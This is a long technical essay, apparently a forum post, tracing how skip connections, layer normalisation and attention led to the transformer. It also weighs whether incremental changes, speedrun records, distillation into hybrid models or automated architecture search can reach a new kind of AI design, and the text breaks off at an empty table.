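Skip connections came from image recognition. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that a network with 34 layers had a higher error rate than one with 18 (28.54% against 27.94%). The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle it could have matched the shallower one by using its extra layers to copy their input, but training did not find that solution. The researchers therefore had each block of layers compute only a correction F(x) and added it to the block's input, giving x + F(x). The layers in a block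 could then copy the input by outputting zero. This reduced the 34-layer network's error rate to 25.03% without adding any weights, and a group of much deeper networks won that year's main image-recognition contest.

The formula resembles the LSTM's memory, which also adds new content to a stored value, but the LSTM does this from one word to the next and a skip connection does it from one layer to the next. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence. He and colleagues compare their design with highway networks, which were introduced the same year and put gates on their skip connections.

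Language researchers soon adopted skip connections. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, report that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. With skip connections, they could use eight layers each in the encoder and decoder, which were joined by attention. By September 2016, a leading translation system combined the LSTM, attention and skip connections.

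It also shows how much recurrence constrained its designers. They spread each copy of the model over eight processors, roughly one layer to each, so that a layer could start before the one below had finished the sentence. A layer that works in both directions can't be staggered this way, so they used only one, at the bottom of the encoder. They also took the attention signal from the bottom layer of the decoder, because taking it from the top would have kept the decoder's layers from running in parallel.

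Layer normalisation began as a way to fix a problem with recurrent networks. An earlier method, batch normalisation, speeds up training by rescaling each unit's input according to its average and spread over a batch of examples. In a recurrent network this requires separate statistics for every time step, and there are none for step 60 if no training sentence was that long. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) instead took the average μ and spread σ over all the units of a layer for a single example, and replaced each input a by (a − μ)/σ, followed by a learned rescaling. This reduced training time in their experiments, which concentrated on recurrent networks. The transformer also uses layer normalisation, although it is not a recurrent network.

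Attention within a single text also started inside an LSTM. Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, gave every token its own memory slot. An ordinary LSTM updates the memory from the previous step, but theirs updates a weighted mix of all earlier slots. On a standard collection of about a million words, a one-layer network reached a perplexity of 108, against 115 for a plain LSTM. With three layers it reached 102, against 107 for the best of the other LSTM variants they tried. This direct change to the leading kind of language model helped immediately, but the network still had to process tokens one at a time.

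Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, removed that restriction on the smaller problem of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their network uses attention to match words across the two sentences, compares each matched pair separately and adds up the results, with no recurrence. It got 86.3% right with 382,000 weights, the same accuracy as a version of Cheng and colleagues' network with 3.4 million. An optional layer of attention within each sentence, an idea they credit to Cheng and colleagues, raised accuracy to 86.8%.

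The basic version ignored word order, and the optional layer added only rough information about the distance between words. Both versions wrongly classified "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" as following from a sentence in which horses pull a carriage with a dog in it. Any larger model without recurrence would need a better way to represent order.

Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the four authors, is a direct link between this work and the transformer. According to the 2017 paper's contribution note, he proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention.

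### What the 2017 paper changed

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept the encoder and decoder but rebuilt their layers from attention and small fully connected networks. Each decoder layer also attends to the source sentence. Each of these components has a skip connection and layer normalisation around it. Most of these parts had already worked in other models.

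| Part of the 2017 transformer | Earlier use | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 2014 | Recurrent translators |
| Attention to the source sentence | 2014 | Recurrent translator |
| Skip connections | 2015 | Image recognition, then translation |
| Layer normalisation | 2016 | Mainly recurrent networks |
| Attention within one text | 2016 | LSTM language model, sentence comparison |
| Several attention heads | None known to its designers | – |
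| Scaling by 1/√d | None known to its designers | – |
| Positions as sine waves | Other position codes by 2017 | Convolutional translator |

The details at the bottom of the table solved problems that relying on attention alone had created or worsened. Attention returns an average, which blurs the positions it combines. Vaswani and colleagues split the computation into eight heads, each with queries and keys of 64 numbers, so every position receives eight different averages instead of one.

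The scaling keeps those averages from depending almost entirely on a single position too early in training. If the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and each list has 64 numbers, then their dot product has a standard deviation of √64 = 8. Two positions whose scores differ by 8 would receive shares in a ratio of e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1, and a small change to the weights would barely change those shares. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces the ratio to e, or about 2.7 to 1, so gradient descent can adjust both shares.

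Attention computes a sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms, so the designers had to represent word order explicitly. They added a second list of numbers to each token's list, made of sines and cosines of the token's position at different frequencies.

The larger version scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, two points above the best earlier group of models, and took less computation to train. To learn which parts mattered, Vaswani and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or alter one component at a time. They tested these changes on a separate set of sentences, where the standard version scored 25.8.

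| Change to the standard version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| One attention head instead of 8 | 24.9 |
| 32 heads instead of 8 | 25.4 |
| Queries and keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| 2 layers instead of 6 | 23.7 |
| Fully connected networks twice as wide | 26.2 |
| Learned position lists instead of sine waves | 25.7 |
| No dropout (a training method that randomly switches off units) | 24.6 |

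Reducing the depth hurt performance the most, though it also removed nearly half of the weights. Dropout, which is part of the training method, mattered more than the number of heads. Whether the position encodings were sine waves or learned made almost no difference.

Some LessWrong readers thought that details such as multiple heads had been important to the paper's results, and the ablations partly support this view. In the main comparison, the standard transformer beat the best earlier single model by about 1.3 points. If using a single head had lowered its score by 0.9 points there, as it did in the ablations, most of that lead would have disappeared.

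But no ablation restored recurrence, or removed the skip connections, the layer normalisation, the scaling or all information about position. The comparison with earlier translation systems does not isolate the effect of recurrence either, because those systems differed from the transformer in many other ways. The experiments therefore measure the effects of adjustable details in the new design, but leave open how much its most famous change, dropping recurrence, contributed.

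### Whether removing recurrence was one large step

Compared with Google's 2016 translator, the transformer replaced the LSTM with attention as the main operation in every layer at once. Vaswani and colleagues report no series of intermediate models in which attention replaced the LSTM one layer at a time. The change could count as one edit, because the same substitution was made everywhere, or as a change to nearly all of the network, because it affected every layer.

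The transformer had other close relatives besides Google's translator. Some translators had already replaced recurrence with convolutions, in which each position combines information from a few neighbours, so that they could process all positions in parallel. One of them, ConvS2S, also used attention from the decoder to the source. A combination of several ConvS2S models had the best earlier scores on both language pairs in the 2017 comparison. The main remaining change was to replace convolution with attention within the text. This made distant words easier to connect, because the number of operations needed to relate two positions grows with the distance between them in ConvS2S but stays the same with attention.

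The properties that separate a transformer from an LSTM appeared at different times. Cheng and colleagues' recurrent network had a memory that grew with the text. Parikh and colleagues' sentence-comparison model and the convolutional translators processed text in parallel. The 2017 transformer combined both properties in a model that could produce text.

So removing recurrence was one substantial step, with close precedents on either side. Ruthenis was right that engineers moved between separate designs rather than along a continuum. The record fits less well with his broader claim that small inventions, unlike small evolutionary steps, do not add up to large changes. Over twenty years the small inventions did add up, and researchers valued nearly every intermediate network for its own results.

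The historical evidence gives less support to the idea that engineers arrived at the transformer by adjusting the best system available. The transformer combined several lines of work, some of which were well behind the best systems of their time or came from another field. In 2015 the best translation systems were phrase-based, and someone who studied only those would have missed both the image networks that supplied skip connections and the recurrent networks that led to Google's translator.

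### A clearer break in machine translation

One LessWrong reader suggested a better example of a new kind of technology, the neural translators that displaced phrase-based ones from 2014 onwards. A phrase-based system looks up short phrases in a large table of possible translations and assembles the most probable sentence from them. Engineers tune its many small components separately. A neural translator is one network trained as a whole, with no phrase table, and no series of improvements to the table would produce one.

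The two designs were combined, however, in the months before attention was introduced. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes a recurrent encoder and decoder that scored entries in a phrase table and improved the older system. Bahdanau and colleagues then started from this kind of network and had it translate unaided, so a component of the older system became an ancestor of the system that replaced it.

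Sutskever and colleagues also tried a hybrid, using LSTMs to re-rank 1,000 candidate translations of each sentence from a phrase-based system. It scored 36.5 BLEU, higher than their networks scored alone. In 2014, a team that wanted the best score right away had good reason to keep the phrase-based system. Purely neural systems overtook such hybrids later, after the introduction of attention, skip connections and a better treatment of rare words.

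Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neural systems had been less accurate than phrase-based ones, especially with very large amounts of training data. But when human judges compared translations of isolated simple sentences, Google's neural system made 60% fewer errors on average than the company's phrase-based one. Ruthenis described this pattern with the horse and the car.

Even this break was incomplete. Phrase-based systems depend on alignment, the matching of words in one language to words in the other, and Parikh and colleagues describe attention as its neural counterpart. But neural translation inherited an idea from phrase-based systems, whereas the transformer inherited working components and much of its training procedure from earlier neural networks. The end of phrase-based translation is therefore a better precedent for a new kind of AI displacing LLMs than the arrival of the transformer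 is.

### From 2017 to 2026

The transformer has kept changing. Most language models now use only the decoder, because they extend a text instead of translating one. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) found that the best models still used this basic design at the end of 2025. Among open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, he saw developers settling on a mixture of experts and at least one form of attention that needs less computation.

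A mixture of experts replaces the fully connected network in a layer with many such networks and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. If the router picks 4 of 64, each token uses only a sixteenth of these weights, so developers can make the model much larger without a matching rise in the computation per token. The method is now a standard part of transformers, but engineers first used it to extend the recurrent models that transformers displaced. A translator with a mixture of experts was the best earlier single model in the 2017 comparison. The method's inventors included Noam Shazeer, who also proposed the transformer's multiple heads.

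Some forms of attention use less memory or computation by sharing keys and values, storing them in compressed form, or looking only at a window of recent tokens. Vaswani and colleagues had already proposed the window for very long texts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone further in its V3.2 model with sparse attention, in which each position draws on a selected subset of the earlier text.

Recurrence has come back too. Raschka points to Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, which use Gated DeltaNet layers, and to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, which uses layers from the Mamba family. Olmo Hybrid followed in 2026. These layers differ from the kind of recurrence that the 2017 paper removed. An LSTM computes its gates from its own previous output, so each step has to wait for the one before it. A DeltaNet layer computes its keys, values and step sizes without that output, and its memory update is linear,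 which lets hardware combine many steps at once during training.

Since 2017, developers of open models seem to have replaced parts gradually, as in the invented Laboratory A. A hybrid with a mixture of experts has lost the original transformer's encoder, most of its full attention layers and the single fully connected network in each layer. It still alternates between operations that mix positions and operations that treat each position separately, and it keeps skip connections and normalisation. At each stage developers had a working model that they thought worth releasing.

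Raschka expected the transformer to remain the basis of the best models for at least a couple more years, with more of these modifications. He also mentioned text diffusion models, which refine many positions of a text together instead of writing from left to right. The largest open one, with 100 billion weights, performed about as well as a conventional model with 30 billion. Such models usually still contain a transformer, so they differ mainly in how they are trained and how they generate text.

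This evidence does not establish the architecture of the strongest closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their leading systems. Raschka could cite only a rumour that GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4. Outsiders cannot count the changes from one closed model to the next, or rule out that a laboratory has replaced something fundamental.

A closed model's performance is only indirect evidence of its architecture. In January 2025, DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 was comparable to the best closed models. Its published design was a transformer with a mixture of experts, so reaching the frontier then didn't require a secret architecture. Closed laboratories may still have had one, and the comparison becomes less informative with each new generation of closed models.

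## Can small steps reach a different design? The argument from search, and tests of it

Engineers reached the transformer through a series of inventions, most of them useful when they appeared. We cannot infer from that history whether developers could reach another kind of design by adjusting today's language models. Ruthenis had a general reason to think they could not.

### The substrate argument

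His reply in the LessWrong thread breaks down into five premises.

1. Small changes add up to a qualitative change only in a search that is continuous, or nearly so.
2. Such a search needs a general-purpose substrate, a common medium in which every candidate is one setting of the same variables.
3. The substrate must also link any two candidates by a path on which everything in between is useful.
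4. Evolution has such a substrate in the genome, and gradient descent has one in the weights of a network.
5. Technology has no such substrate, so inventors have to make discrete jumps.

He wrote that nobody invented the airplane by improving carriages, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. If he is right, developers who keep adjusting LLMs will get better LLMs but never a different kind of design.

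The most important part of Ruthenis's test is the requirement that intermediate designs be useful. Without it, technology would pass easily, since a chain of small edits connects nearly any two architectures.

His claim about weights was also too strong. For example, a network can have one input x, two hidden units and no added constants. Each unit applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Unit 1 has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and unit 2 has incoming and outgoing weights of −1, so the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. If the two units trade places, the network still computes x, but with different weights. Halfway along the straight line between the two settings, every weight is 0, and so is the output. Any other continuous path also fails, because unit 1's incoming weight must still go from 1 to −1 and unit 2's from −1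 to 1. When the first of them reaches 0, the network stops responding to inputs of one sign, positive or negative.

A third, idle unit solves the problem. It can gradually take over unit 1's job, so that unit 1 can turn around without affecting the output and then take over from unit 2. Unit 2 can then turn around in the same way and take over from the third unit. The output equals x throughout. So whether small steps can connect two networks depends partly on how much spare capacity they have, and large networks usually have a lot.

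Gradient descent needs only some downhill route from its starting point to a good setting, not a path between every pair of settings. Evolution likewise didn't need a path from oaks to whales. Both processes rely on having at least one useful variation near most starting points, and on long chains of such variations leading far away. This condition is weaker than the one Ruthenis stated, and it is much less obvious that technology fails it.

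One reader thought that Ruthenis had just described neural networks and backpropagation, the method that computes the gradients. Ruthenis had already named the weights as a substrate, but the comment points to a gap in his argument. Training can reach a great many programs without changing the architecture. If one of them would amount to AGI, and training could find it, developers would not need a new design, and whether small steps could lead to one would matter much less.

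### Discrete steps and many developers

The same reader pointed out that evolution also moves in discrete steps. A point mutation replaces one DNA letter with another, so a gene of 1,000 letters has exactly 3,000 neighbours that differ by one substitution. Ruthenis had written "continuous(-ish)", which allows for this. But if evolution is discrete too, then the discreteness of inventions doesn't distinguish technology from evolution, and the question is whether a useful variation lies one step away.

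The reader added that if tens of thousands of developers each tried hundreds of small alternatives, a few might hit on the transformer. This works only if a few changes are enough to reach the next useful design. If an architecture has 20 parts, with five options for each, then 80 designs differ from it in one part, and 10,000 developers trying 100 designs each could test every one thousands of times. But if the nearest better design differs in ten parts, and no design in between is any good, the developers would have to search about 190 billion designs, and their million trials would cover roughly one in 190,000. To find a design that far away, developers need useful intermediates or some idea of where to look.

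### The NanoGPT speedrun

The participant who had objected that progress needs only many separate sources of improvement gave the example of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. At the time, 21 innovations had made training 15 times as fast. They affected nearly every part of the process, from the attention layers to the software version.

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun start from the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and train on eight Nvidia H100 processors until the loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. Each record is a version of the code that beats the previous best time. The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contestants cut it to 3 minutes by January 2025, made little progress until July, and then reached 2 minutes 20 seconds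 within about three months. By March 2026 the record was about 1 minute 26 seconds, 31 times as fast as the original.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified all 77 records by where the idea came from and how deep it was. Multiplying the speed-ups in the three rows below gives about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Example |
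|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7 times | FlashAttention 3, a library for computing attention faster |
| Adapted with significant changes | 3.0 times | A pattern of skip connections from the U-net, a network for images |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 times | Muon, a new rule for turning gradients into weight changes |

Shallow and moderate ideas account for a factor of about 21. If the factors for each class of depth multiply in the same way, deeper ideas account for about 1.5. A shallow idea can produce a large gain. One record was 30% faster, mostly because the code was moved to a newly released attention library. Early records mainly changed the architecture, later ones concerned attention and how work was divided among processors, and the latest include more work on the weight-update rule and low-level code. One recent record, which the organisers credit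 jointly to an AI agent and a person, came with the discovery that the compiled code had ignored a setting for months.

A single researcher made the classification with help from an AI programming assistant, so it involves judgement. The list of records also omits contestants' failed attempts. Even so, the list supports the objection well as a claim about pace, because many unrelated small improvements produced a large gain, although with a pause of about half a year.

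The contest supports the claim about design much less. Every record had to beat the one before, which is the strictest standard for a viable path, and after 77 successful steps the model is much faster but still relies on attention. One of the later inventions, Paired Head Attention, is a new form of attention. This doesn't prove that small steps can't lead further, because contestants who train a tiny model for two minutes have little reason to replace attention with something that saves memory on long texts.

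The contest would also miss some valuable designs. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* notes that the contest does not capture effects that depend on scale and that it suffers from benchmark hacking, in which contestants exploit the details of the test. METR cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the largest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer. If a similar contest had started from a small LSTM, the transformer might have looked like a modest improvement or none.

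### What Ruthenis withdrew and what he kept

After readers listed the inventions between early networks and the transformer, Ruthenis changed his argument. He withdrew the premise that technology has no continuous space of possible artefacts, and suggested that the ideas a human mind can conceive essentially form such a space.

This concession also changes what counts as a useful intermediate. An animal with a half-formed wing has to survive and breed, but a designer can learn what to change from a drawing of an aircraft whose engine is too heavy for it to fly. If the small steps are changes to ideas, an intermediate only has to give somebody a reason to continue. That condition is much easier to meet, and it removes the general reason why small steps could not lead to a new kind of design.

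He still held that a new technology often does not descend from the current leader. He expected AGI to come from a line of research that is now out of favour, not from tinkering with LLMs. He thought this would look continuous in retrospect but surprising in advance.

That last prediction is hard to reconcile with *A Bear Case*, where Ruthenis allowed that the decisive change might be a slight tweak to the LLM architecture. His opponent noticed that a tweaked LLM would share the lineage of today's models. Ruthenis could reply that he listed the tweak only as one possibility. His objection to the first reader would then be a judgement about which possibility is more likely, and the substrate argument would no longer support it.

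Researchers can measure how bad the intermediates are by changing one network towards another in steps, training it at every stage and testing its performance.

### From a ResNet towards a vision transformer

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) did this with image classifiers. They started with a ResNet, a convolutional network that slides small filters over the image and uses the skip connections introduced by He and colleagues. They changed it step by step to be more like the Swin Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and applies attention within small windows. They borrowed ideas from Swin but never added attention itself.

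The researchers tested the network on ImageNet, where it assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. They trained it from scratch at every stage, and for the smaller of two sizes they averaged three runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, for the smaller network, how many billions of operations it needs to process one image. A channel is one of the numbers that the network stores for each position in the image.

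| Change, added to all those above it | Smaller network | Computation | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet | 76.13 | 4.09 | 78.20 |
| Training method used for vision transformers | 78.82 | 4.09 | 81.14 |
| Blocks redistributed among the network's four stages | 79.36 | 4.53 | 81.33 |
| Image cut into small patches at the start | 79.51 | 4.42 | 81.59 |
| **Filters that each work on a single channel** | **78.28** | 2.35 | **80.54** |
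| More channels | 80.50 | 5.27 | 81.85 |
| Blocks that are widest in the middle | 80.64 | 4.64 | 82.64 |
| **Filters moved to the start of the block** | **79.92** | 4.07 | **82.04** |
| Filters that cover 7 × 7 positions instead of 3 × 3 | 80.57 | 4.15 | 82.30 |
| A smoother activation function | 80.62 | 4.15 | 82.19 |
| One activation function per block | 81.27 | 4.15 | 82.71 |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.41 | 4.15 | 83.17 |
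| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 81.47 | 4.46 | 83.35 |
| Separate layers that reduce the resolution | 81.97 | 4.49 | 83.60 |
| *Swin Transformer, for comparison* | 81.30 | 4.50 | 83.50 |

The final network, ConvNeXt, beat the Swin Transformer at both sizes with about the same amount of computation. Every adopted stage was a working classifier that scored at least as well as the ResNet trained with the original method, so the path is viable by the standard that each intermediate must work.

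The sequence does not meet the standard that each step must improve on the last, because accuracy fell clearly at the two steps in bold. The first fall, however, depends on how one divides the steps. Single-channel filters cut the computation nearly in half, and the researchers then added channels, which raised it above its original level. If these two changes count as one step, accuracy rises from 79.51 to 80.50.

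The second fall is harder to remove. The researchers moved the filters because larger filters would need less computation in the new position. After they had enlarged the filters and replaced the activation function, the smaller network scored 80.62, still no better than the 80.64 it had before the move, and it passed that score only with the next change. The larger network dropped from 82.64 to 82.04 and also needed three more changes to pass its earlier score. A search that accepted only improvements in accuracy would have rejected the move. It might have found another route, for example by removing activation functions earlier, but the researchers did not report trying that order. A search that also counted computation might have accepted the move, since the smaller network needed 11% less computation once the filters had been moved and enlarged.

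When the researchers first added separate layers to reduce the resolution, training diverged, meaning the error grew instead of settling. They fixed this by adding normalisation wherever the resolution changes, and the combination gave the best network in the series. A search that tested the new layers alone would have discarded them.

The series also shows how easy it is to credit an architecture with gains that come from elsewhere. Of the 5.84 points that the smaller network gained, 2.69 came from the new training method, before any change to the design. Earlier comparisons between transformers and older convolutional networks often mixed the two kinds of gain.

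The experiment is limited evidence about search because Liu and colleagues knew their destination and adapted every design choice from vision transformers. They could accept a temporary drop in performance because they had a finished network that showed the parts working together. Their result shows that a path exists, but not that a search without a known destination would find it. The history gives some reason to doubt that it would. By their account, researchers had studied all of these design choices separately in convolutional networks over the previous decade. People combined them only after a rival design had shown them what to aim for. Older training methods may be part of the reason this didn't happen sooner, since some of the changes might not have helped without the newer methods.

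The steps also don't lead all the way to a transformer. ConvNeXt took over much of a transformer's layout, including the separation between operations that mix positions and operations that mix channels, but it still uses fixed filters where a transformer uses attention. It matched the transformer's performance, which is a success for someone who wants a better image classifier, but the experiment didn't test whether small steps can turn convolution into attention.

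### Changes that preserve what a network computes

Liu and colleagues threw away the weights at every stage and trained again. Doing this with a large language model would be very expensive, but developers can make some changes to the architecture without losing anything the model has learned.

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced two such changes. The first widens a layer by copying units. Suppose a unit outputs 3 and connects to a unit in the next layer with weight 4, so it contributes 12. If an engineer adds a copy and gives each of the two an outgoing weight of 2, they contribute 6 + 6 = 12. In general, the engineer divides the unit's outgoing weights by the number of identical units, and the network's output stays the same for every input. Identical units would learn identically, so the engineer adds a little noise to the copies unless the training method already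 treats them differently.

The second change makes a network deeper. The engineer inserts a layer that at first passes its input on unchanged, then lets training change it. This requires an activation function whose output stays the same when the function is applied again. ReLU qualifies, since ReLU(ReLU(5)) = ReLU(5) = 5. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, does not, since it turns 0 into 0.5 and then 0.5 into about 0.62. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) shows that tanh, another S-shaped curve, also fails. The choice of activation function, which designers made for other reasons, can therefore determine whether there is a smooth path to a deeper network.

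Chen and colleagues tested both changes on ImageNet. In one experiment, they trained a narrow network, in which most layers had 30% of the usual weights, then widened it to the standard size. The widened network learned faster than one that started from random weights and became just as accurate. Because the larger network starts at the smaller one's final level of performance, it never goes through a period of low performance.

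For changes in size, engineers therefore have something close to the substrate that Ruthenis said technology lacks. They can go from a small network to a larger one through intermediate networks, each at least as good as the last, as long as training improves the network at each stage. The copied units play the same role as the spare unit in the example with two ReLUs.

However, the method only adds units and layers, and the new layers are of the same kind as the old, so the network stays within one family of designs. Chen and colleagues also tried a general method by which a network of any architecture could learn from a network of any other. They gave the new network extra layers that had to predict the old network's internal values. This brought no worthwhile speed-up over ordinary training, and they moved on to the narrower methods.

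### Converting trained transformers

Replacing softmax attention with a recurrent layer changes what the network computes, because no fixed-size memory can reproduce softmax attention exactly. Developers therefore have to retrain the converted model. They do this by distillation, in which the converted model (the student) learns to imitate a trained network (the teacher).

*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes the usual way to convert an attention model into a partly recurrent one. Developers first train each new recurrent layer to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaces. Then they train the whole converted model to match the original's next-token probabilities. The paper converts two open language models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B-RL, into hybrids by replacing 75% of their full attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. Developers can now transfer between these two particular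 architectures, ten years after Chen and colleagues gave up on transfer between arbitrary ones.

The usual measure of the remaining difference is the KL divergence, Σ p·ln(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for each possible next token and q is the student's. It is zero if their probabilities are identical. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens and the student assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9·ln(1.5) + 0.1·ln(0.25), or about 0.23.

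*Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* uses this measure to decide which attention layers to keep, favoring those that bring the student closer to the teacher. Hybrids commonly keep one attention layer for every three or seven linear ones, at regular intervals, but the paper reports strong retrieval from long texts when the layers are chosen with this measure. So two hybrids with the same number of replaced layers can differ in how well they work, depending on which layers were replaced.

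A converted model can perform very badly before retraining, and *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) explains why. The simplest conversion copies the teacher's weights for queries, keys and values into the new layer. But Gated DeltaNet also has gates that set how fast its memory fades, and these have no counterpart in softmax attention. If a gate multiplies the memory by 0.9 at every token, about 0.5% of an entry is left after 50 tokens, compared with about 95% if it multiplies by 0.999. A layer with a badly set gate may lose information that the rest of the network needs, and retraining has to repair this first.

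The paper's remedy is to calibrate the new layer before distillation. In the worst case, this cut the initial perplexity by a factor of 88, and it made hybrids that had failed outright usable before any further training. Distillation then needed 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer tokens to reach the same quality. The architecture was the same with and without calibration, so much of the apparent gap between the two designs came from how the developers had moved from one to the other.

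This matters for the requirement that every intermediate be useful. Someone who tested the hybrid right after copying the weights would have concluded that no viable path ran through it. Developers who expect the hybrid to work can keep training it, because nobody has to use the model while it performs badly. In evolution, a lineage of animals cannot go through several unfit generations to reach a better design later.

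Retraining may not restore all of the original model's abilities. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that conversion may weaken instruction following and the behaviour instilled by alignment training. During conversion, its models were trained on ordinary educational web text, which contains little of what the teacher learned in the last stages of its own training. A developer who checked only the loss on web text could therefore miss the damage. The paper describes this as a shortcoming of all existing methods of this kind, and says that how to recover the original model's abilities efficiently is an open question.

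Conversion is still the most direct evidence that engineers can get from one architecture to another by degrees. It is weaker evidence that this route leads to new abilities. The training rewards the student for matching its teacher's outputs, so a successful conversion shows that the new architecture can hold most of what a transformer has learned. To find out whether it can learn something a transformer cannot, developers have to train it on something other than a transformer's outputs.

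## What automated architecture search has and has not found

In neural architecture search, a program proposes a design, trains it, scores it and uses the scores to decide what to try next, often for thousands of candidates. The search has no target design, whereas the researchers who rebuilt the ResNet and the developers who converted transformers into hybrids knew which design they wanted to reach. It is therefore a more direct test of whether repeated modification leads to new kinds of architecture.

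An architecture search program has three parts. The search space is the set of designs it can represent. The proposal method picks the next candidate, for example by mutating a good earlier one. The score is usually the accuracy or loss after a short training run. Any of these can keep a search near its starting point. A better design may lie outside the space, the proposals may rarely come near it, or its score may understate its quality.

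Early search spaces were narrow. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) observes that many were so heavily biased that random search performed well in them. If random choices produce good networks, the people who defined the search space have already done most of the design work.

### Making the choice of design continuous

Testing designs one at a time takes a lot of computation. One evolutionary search for image classifiers took 3,150 GPU-days, or more than eight years on a single graphics processor. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) reduced this to a few GPU-days by representing the choice between operations as numbers that gradient descent can adjust.

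DARTS designs a cell, a small network that the final model repeats many times. In the version for images, each connection in the cell needs one operation from a list of eight: four kinds of convolution, two ways of summarising neighbouring positions, a plain copy, and zero, which removes the connection. During the search, every connection applies all eight and takes a weighted average of the results:

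ō(x) = Σₒ sₒ·o(x), where sₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)

Each operation o has an adjustable number αₒ, and the softmax converts these numbers into the operations' shares. Three operations with α values of 2, 1 and 0 would have shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The search alternates between changing the network's weights to reduce the loss on training images and changing α to reduce the loss on a separate set of images.

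The researchers get an ordinary network at the end by keeping the strongest operation on each connection and the two strongest connections into each node. They discard everything else, including the weights, and train the resulting network from scratch.

This rounding can lose what the search gained. Suppose the ideal output of a connection is 5, and three operations output 8, 2 and 6. With shares of 0.46, 0.48 and 0.06, their weighted sum is exactly 5 (3.68 + 0.96 + 0.36). Rounding keeps only the second operation, because it has the largest share, and the output falls to 2. The third operation alone would have come closest, at 6, but the search had given it the smallest share. Retraining may repair some of the damage, because the remaining operation can adapt to working alone, but it can't restore the operations that rounding removed.

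The final DARTS network misclassified 2.76% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, while the best evolved network misclassified 2.55%. The DARTS figure was measured after rounding and retraining, so we can't tell from it how much the rounding reduced accuracy.

DARTS provides the continuous substrate that Ruthenis said technology lacks, but only among the operations on its list. Liu, Simonyan and Yang also used it to design a language model, a year after the transformer appeared. The candidate operations, used inside a recurrent cell, were copying the input, outputting zero, and applying a linear map followed by a simple activation function, so the search could not have found attention. It did find a recurrent network that beat a carefully tuned LSTM.

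### Searches built on basic operations

David So and colleagues searched a much wider space, in which programs combine low-level functions such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention is not a ready-made unit, so a program has to build it from these functions, and a mutation can in principle turn it into something else.

But most programs in such a space are useless. Of the random programs as long as a transformer, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The researchers therefore filled the starting population with copies of the transformer. The search then tested about 25,000 candidates for an average of 1.1 hours each and scored them by perplexity.

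Two changes account for most of the improvement in the winner, Primer. One squares the output of the ReLU activation function, so that an input of 3 gives 9 instead of 3. The other blends each position's query, key and value with those of the two positions before it. At 500 million weights, a standard transformer needed 4.2 times as much compute as Primer to reach the same quality. At 1.9 billion weights, Primer needed a third of the standard transformer's compute, and the savings grew as the researchers trained with more compute. Some of the other changes, such as multiplying internal values by −1.12, did nothing useful.

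These are substantial gains, but engineers can add both changes to an existing transformer without redesigning it. The search could have returned a very different design, but it returned an improved transformer. An earlier Google search, the Evolved Transformer (2019), also started from the transformer and produced an improved version, with added convolutions and gated units. A smaller version matched the quality of the original large transformer with 37.6% fewer weights.

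AutoML-Zero (2020) started with empty programs and mutated basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, then known refinements such as averaging the weights. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes the amount of computation it requires as prohibitive. AutoML-Zero is still the best example of a search without foresight reaching a different kind of design, since nobody gave it a network to modify. But the tasks were tiny, and people had known the main result for decades.

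### Language models that write the changes

A language model can propose a large edit that leaves the code able to run, which random mutation seldom does. In several recent systems, the model writes new architectures as code and receives the results of each attempt before making the next.

Automated architecture search systems differ in their starting points. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-Arch, which modifies DeltaNet. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) presents Genesys, which starts from several known language-model designs. AgentNAS (Jeong and colleagues) and the system described in *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) have no human-supplied starting network.

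| System | Starting design | Models tested | Main result | How it judges candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
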